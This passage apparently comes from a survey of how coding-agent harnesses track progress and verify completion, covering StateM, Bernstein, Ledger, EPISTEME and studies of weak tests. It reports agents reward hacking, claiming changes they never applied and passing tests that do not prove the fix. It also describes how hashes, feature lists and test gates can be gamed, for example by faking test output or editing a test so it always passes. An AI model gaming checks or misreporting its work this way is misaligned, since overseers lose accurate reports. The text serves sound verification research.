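| ChainSWE: average recorded tokens | 24,900 | 208,000 | 35,300 |

Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. The RefactorBench percentages are consistent with 5 and 6 completed chains out of 17, and the ChainSWE percentages with 40 and 45 fixed bugs out of 114. StateHarness also broke more working tests than plain Claude Code, and on ChainSWE it used about 42% more tokens. The true increase is probably larger, because the count leaves out some of the tokens used by a separate diagnostic session, which rereads the records when the agent seems stuck.

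The evaluation of StateHarness did not include an ablation (a test that removes one part at a time), so it is unknown how much of the gains came from the records. StateHarness also searches the project for callers, tests and documentation that a change might affect. That search alone could explain much of the improvement on imports and documentation.

Zou and colleagues didn't score the records' accuracy either. Their count of leftover inconsistencies combines outdated statements in the records with broken tests, outdated function calls and old documentation, and they give no separate figure for the records. In one LHTB task, the agent correctly noted that its compression results missed their targets and that more calibration might help, but it stopped with the work unfinished.

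On ChainSWE, the audited system fixed fewer bugs than plain Claude Code and took seven times as long, although it did better on LHTB. Verifying each step evidently doesn't guarantee better work. But Zou and colleagues were comparing a rival system with their own, and they didn't check whether its audited records were more accurate.

### Conditions for moving on

An agent can ignore a reminder, so some designs block its progress until it meets a condition. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a job into states such as "plan", "execute" and "review". A runbook file sets out the work for each state and the conditions for leaving it. When the agent asks to move on, the software checks those conditions and keeps the agent in its current state if any of them fails.

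The conditions vary in strength. StateM can run a command, inspect a file, wait for a person's approval or request a review from a model. It can also present a checklist that the agent only has to confirm, which Qin and colleagues call self-attestation and don't treat as proof.

The example runbook mostly trusts the agent to keep the progress file accurate. The agent gets a message to update progress.md before it leaves "execute". The only automatic check on the file happens earlier, when the agent leaves "plan", and it tests only whether the file exists and isn't empty. A file containing just "starting work" or last week's notes would pass. A team could write a stricter condition, such as a command that fails if the diff contains a file that progress.md doesn't mention.

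#### How StateM reached 95.3%

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol with StateM succeeded in 424 of 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), or 95.3%. The published score for the same model in Codex without StateM is 84.9%.

Qin and colleagues developed the runbook by running GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, studying its failures and adding instructions and checks. They froze the runbook before trying it with GPT-5.6. The score therefore shows that the runbook worked with a newer model, but only on the tasks used to develop it. They also developed runbooks for BusinessBench, a benchmark of office and software tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The average gain across task families was only 0.55 percentage points.

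The 95.3% is also a raw score. Reviewers flagged nine of the successful attempts for possible reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole without showing the ability the task should measure. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, such attempts score zero on the previous version of the benchmark. Qin and colleagues agree that four of the nine shouldn't count, which lowers the score to 94.4%. If none of the nine counted, it would be 93.3%. The archived leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page doesn't list StateM. Its top entry is GPT-6 Astra in Codex, at 87.4%.

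None of these results isolates the effect of the progress file. Qin and colleagues tested the software, instructions and checks together, and they say their results do not separate even the state machine's contribution from that of the runbook's contents.

The individual cases are better evidence for the value of testing the finished product than for the value of keeping notes. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to set up a web server that publishes whatever a user pushes to a Git repository. It failed all five attempts in the published results without StateM, but succeeded in all five with a runbook that required it to clone the repository, push a change and fetch the resulting page before handing over its work.

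### Receipts that point to files

A condition such as "progress.md isn't empty" doesn't verify any particular entry. Project Progress Desk (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a desktop program that shows the progress of many projects at once, requires evidence for each item. One agent writes a checklist for each project and gives each item a weight. The agents that do the work can't change what counts as finished. They report against the checklist in receipts that each state a result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step.

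The program accepts a receipt only if:

- its items are on the current checklist
- its files are inside the project
- the files match the hashes in the receipt.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash will almost certainly change too.

A partly finished item counts in proportion to how much of it is done. In a simulated project, a set of 30 test runs is worth 30% of the total, so when a receipt raises the number of finished runs from 17 to 23, the project's progress rises from 58.4% to 64.4%. Work without a receipt keeps an agent's earlier estimate, which the program shows in a lighter shade with its date. This is more informative than a todo list, which marks estimates and measured results with the same tick.

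If a supporting file changes later, the program keeps the last valid value and flags the project. This catches stale entries only when the receipt names the changed file. If the receipt for "All tests pass" names only the saved test output, a later edit to the middleware could break the tests without raising a flag.

#### What a matching hash proves

In the rate-limit example, suppose the agent saves its test output as results.txt, which ends with "12 passed, 1 skipped". It files a receipt that says "All tests pass" and gives the file's hash. The item is on the checklist, the file is in the project and the hash matches, so the program accepts the receipt, even though the output doesn't show that every test passed. The agent could even have typed "13 passed" into the file without running any tests, and that file's hash would match too.

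The hash proves that the reader has the same file the agent submitted, so someone who opens results.txt and sees the skipped test knows that nobody has replaced the file since. But a person or another program still has to read the file to notice the skipped test.

Ye and colleagues report only experience from daily use. About 30 members of their lab use the program, and one workspace contained 36 projects. They don't report how many receipts were wrong or how often agents finished work without filing one. They plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table, but they will use it to study how people find blocked projects and choose what to do next.

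### Feature lists that only a test can tick

Anthropic's original feature list relied on an instruction to change `passes` only after careful testing. Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents through a plan, has software set the flag. According to Bernstein's *Feature contract*, the person running the agents writes a shell command for each feature. An entry for the rate limit might look like this:

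```
{
  "id": "rate-limit",
  "description": "The server refuses request 101",
  "acceptance_check":
    "pytest tests/limit.py::test_request_101"
}
```

Bernstein runs the command and sets `passes` to true only if it exits with code 0, which usually means success. By default it repeats every check after each stage of the plan and marks a feature as failing again if it has stopped working. An agent can't close the task while any feature fails, unless the person in charge explicitly allows partial completion.

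This is more precise than Anthropic's example hook, which runs the same test suite for every task. It also prevents two problems with Anthropic's feature list, where an agent can tick a feature on its own judgement and the tick can stay after the feature later fails.

The list includes its own hash so that Bernstein can detect when an agent deletes a feature or substitutes an easier command. The hash is in the same file as the list, so an agent could in principle recalculate it after making a change. According to Bernstein's description, its audit log also anchors the list, which could prevent this, but the description doesn't explain how the program compares the two.

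Contrary to the documentation, a weakened check does not always go back to failing. If an agent deletes the test, the command fails. But if the agent edits tests/limit.py so that the test always succeeds, the command and the list's hash stay the same and the feature passes. A skipped test would also count as a pass, as it would with Anthropic's hook. The person in charge can fix both problems by keeping the test files where the agent can't edit them and treating skipped tests as failures.

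The documentation includes no measurements, so the number of false completions that Bernstein prevents is unknown. Like Anthropic's list, Bernstein's doesn't record what the agent changed.

### Logs that the harness writes itself

A harness already handles every tool call, so it can record the agent's actions without asking the model to describe them. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a record, called Ledger. It uses fixed rules, with no extra model calls, to record which parts of each file the agent has read, which files it has edited and which commands it has tried.

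Ledger also flags observations that may be out of date. It counts the edits to each file and the edits across the whole project. If the agent reads the routes file and then edits the config, the project count goes up, so Ledger marks the earlier reading as possibly outdated, even though the routes file hasn't changed. An agent-written note such as "the routes are fine" would stay unchanged.

Ledger shows the model a summary of the record before each turn. It also compares each command with the record before the command runs. It may return an earlier result if the agent asks to reread an unchanged file, and it warns the agent about repeating a test with no edit in between.

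On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 56.2% to 64.2% and cut its costs by 29%. It raised MiniMax M2.5's success rate from 75.8% to 81.0% and cut its costs by 32%. With MiniMax in Codex, success rose from 74.8% to 78.2%. Each agent attempted each task once per setting, but all three gains are statistically significant. Fan and colleagues found no such gain on the same benchmark when their larger models kept a todo list, although they used different models and a different harness.

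An ablation tested Ledger's summary and its checks on commands separately. MiniMax solved 379 tasks without Ledger, 385 with only the summary and 402 with only the checks. The record therefore helped MiniMax mainly by letting software check its commands, more than by giving the model a summary to read. With GPT-5 mini, either part alone produced nearly the whole gain.

#### Actions that a tool log misses

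A log of tool calls covers more than the agent's notes, but it doesn't capture every effect. By design, Ledger omits scratch files and backups, which it identifies by filename. More seriously, a log can contain the command `python setup.py` without showing that the script created a database table. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a tool may start another program, open a file that nobody mentioned or contact a server, and a log of the agent's calls may show none of this.

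One remedy is to compare the files before and after each command. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that keeps an append-only log. Each line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote, with a hash of each file. According to the paper, only comparing the folder before and after a shell command can show what happened. Abdo and Brom's block checks used the same idea, but an agent ran the comparison and decided what to do about the result.

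The operating system can record more, including the programs a command starts. But a process number doesn't show whether the process belonged to the agent, a subagent or something unrelated running at the same time. *ExecWeave* therefore recommends keeping what the agent reported separate from what the machine recorded.

An automatic entry can also mislead if it records an attempt as a result. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, one of the modified agents said it had applied a set of file changes exactly once. The benchmark's records showed that it had never applied them locally, and an expected file was still missing. A "completed" line in the agent's log of effects didn't prove that the files were in the right state. In 13 of 33 such runs, the agent made at least one claim that the records contradicted.

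### Purpose and coverage

Automatic logs and agents' todo lists leave out different information. In the rate-limit example, an automatic log would show that the agent edited the logging helper, ran an installation command and started a server, none of which appear in its todo list. But the log wouldn't show why the agent edited the helper, whether it meant to leave the server running, or which of several commands had been experiments.

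The agent could write, "Changed the logging helper so that refused requests appear in the log". If it is true, this entry would save the next developer some of the work of figuring out what the change did. A list of changed files can't confirm the entry, because the list would be the same if the agent had changed the helper to hide an error message.

A full log also takes up far more of the next agent's context than notes do, as it did in KC and Budathoki's experiment, and a person returning to a project is unlikely to read hundreds of tool calls.

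*EPISTEME* (2026) combines the two kinds of record in one entry. Before each shell command, the agent must declare the type of action and give a reason. The harness then hashes the files in the workspace before and after the command and stores the differences beside the declaration. If the agent calls a command read-only and a file changes, the harness lists the contradiction so a reviewer knows where to start. In a stricter mode, the harness also refuses commands declared read-only that contain an operation known to change files.

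The agent's stated reason is a statement of intent, much like a new todo item, but the harness adds the effect immediately, so the reader doesn't have to rely on the agent to update the entry later. The file comparison can show that a "read-only" command changed something, but it can't confirm that the stated reason was the real one.

EPISTEME's coverage depends on running commands in an isolated environment that has no network access and can write only to the workspace, where the harness can detect every lasting effect. An agent in this environment couldn't complete a task that requires downloading a package or changing a remote database.

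| Design | Who writes the entry | What triggers it | What the agent must show | What can stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateHarness | Agent | Edits and test runs | Nothing beyond the correct format | A failed test recorded as a pass |
| StateM, example runbook | Agent | Leaving a state | A progress file that isn't empty, and a confirmed checklist | Whether the file is current or true |
| Project Progress Desk | Agent, against a checklist by another agent | Finishing a task | Project files with matching hashes | Whether the files support the claim |
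| Bernstein | Software | The end of each stage | A command that returns 0 | Faults the test misses, and all side effects |
| Ledger | Harness | Each read, edit or command | Nothing | Purpose, and effects hidden inside a command |
| EPISTEME | Agent and harness | Each tool call | A declared type and a reason | Whether the reason is true |

### When the test is weak

The main objection to tying entries to tests is that a weak test can make a false entry look proven. A reader who sees only a checkmark may decide to verify the work, but one who sees "passes: true" may assume it has already been verified.

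*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, which wraps the output of its commands in its own object. Calling `flush()` on that object should make waiting text appear at once, but the call never reached the real output. A patch by the model Qwen3-Coder made every write trigger a flush but did not fix the explicit `flush()` call.

The official test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had reached the real output at any point. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call, the patch failed. The patch also caused an error with outputs that can write but have no flush function, though these had worked before. A feature list tied to the official test would have marked this issue as fixed.

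This is a single issue, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) gives some idea by examining the first test that the agent passed in each of 893 runs. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests, and 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. The failure rate was 40% when the agent had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own. Passing a relevant test is therefore better evidence, but still far from conclusive.

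Tests that agents write may be weaker still. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) planted faults in programs to see which the agents' tests would catch. In one setting, the most successful agent wrote a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements. Only 33.8% of the requirements got a test that also caught every fault the developers' test caught. The passing tests caught 91% of those faults on average, so many of the others were only slightly weaker. But one passing test caught just 10 of 110, because it created the data it was supposed to load from the project.

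#### Replies to the objection

A common safeguard is to require a test that fails before the change and passes afterwards. This rules out tests that always pass, including one that an agent has emptied. It wouldn't have caught the bad Django patch, because the official test failed on the original code and passed with both that patch and the correct ones.

*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which models build harnesses, uses what it calls positive controls. One of its tests checks that a harness won't read a file outside the workspace through a link. A harness that can't follow any links would pass, so the benchmark also checks that the harness can read a linked file inside the workspace, and counts the first test as failed if it can't. Similarly, for the rate limit, a test that the server refuses request 101 needs a companion test that it answers the first 100, because a server that refuses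 every request would otherwise pass.

Another approach is to have a separate agent use the finished product, as Anthropic's evaluator did. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells its verifier to test each requirement through the real command, page or interface, and not to rely on a passing test suite alone. If a test is inconclusive or a requirement is ambiguous, the verifier must report the work as unfinished. It must also consider whether it has repeated the coding agent's mistake. Both agents could misread the request in the same way, and this instruction is the only safeguard against that.

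Tests also have advantages that the objection leaves out. In another of Gao's cases, an agent claimed a fix although its own edit had crashed the test program before any tests ran. A gate like Bernstein's would probably have rejected that claim, because a crashed program normally returns an error code. The gate would be less reliable if the command passed its output through another program, since doing so hid the missing tests in some of the runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues.

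Careful wording of an entry can limit the damage from a weak test. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check and what remains unverified. For the Django patch, the claim "Explicit flush works" was false. An accurate entry would have been "The official flush test passes on this commit; not tested separately from writes", and the next developer would have known from it which test to run.
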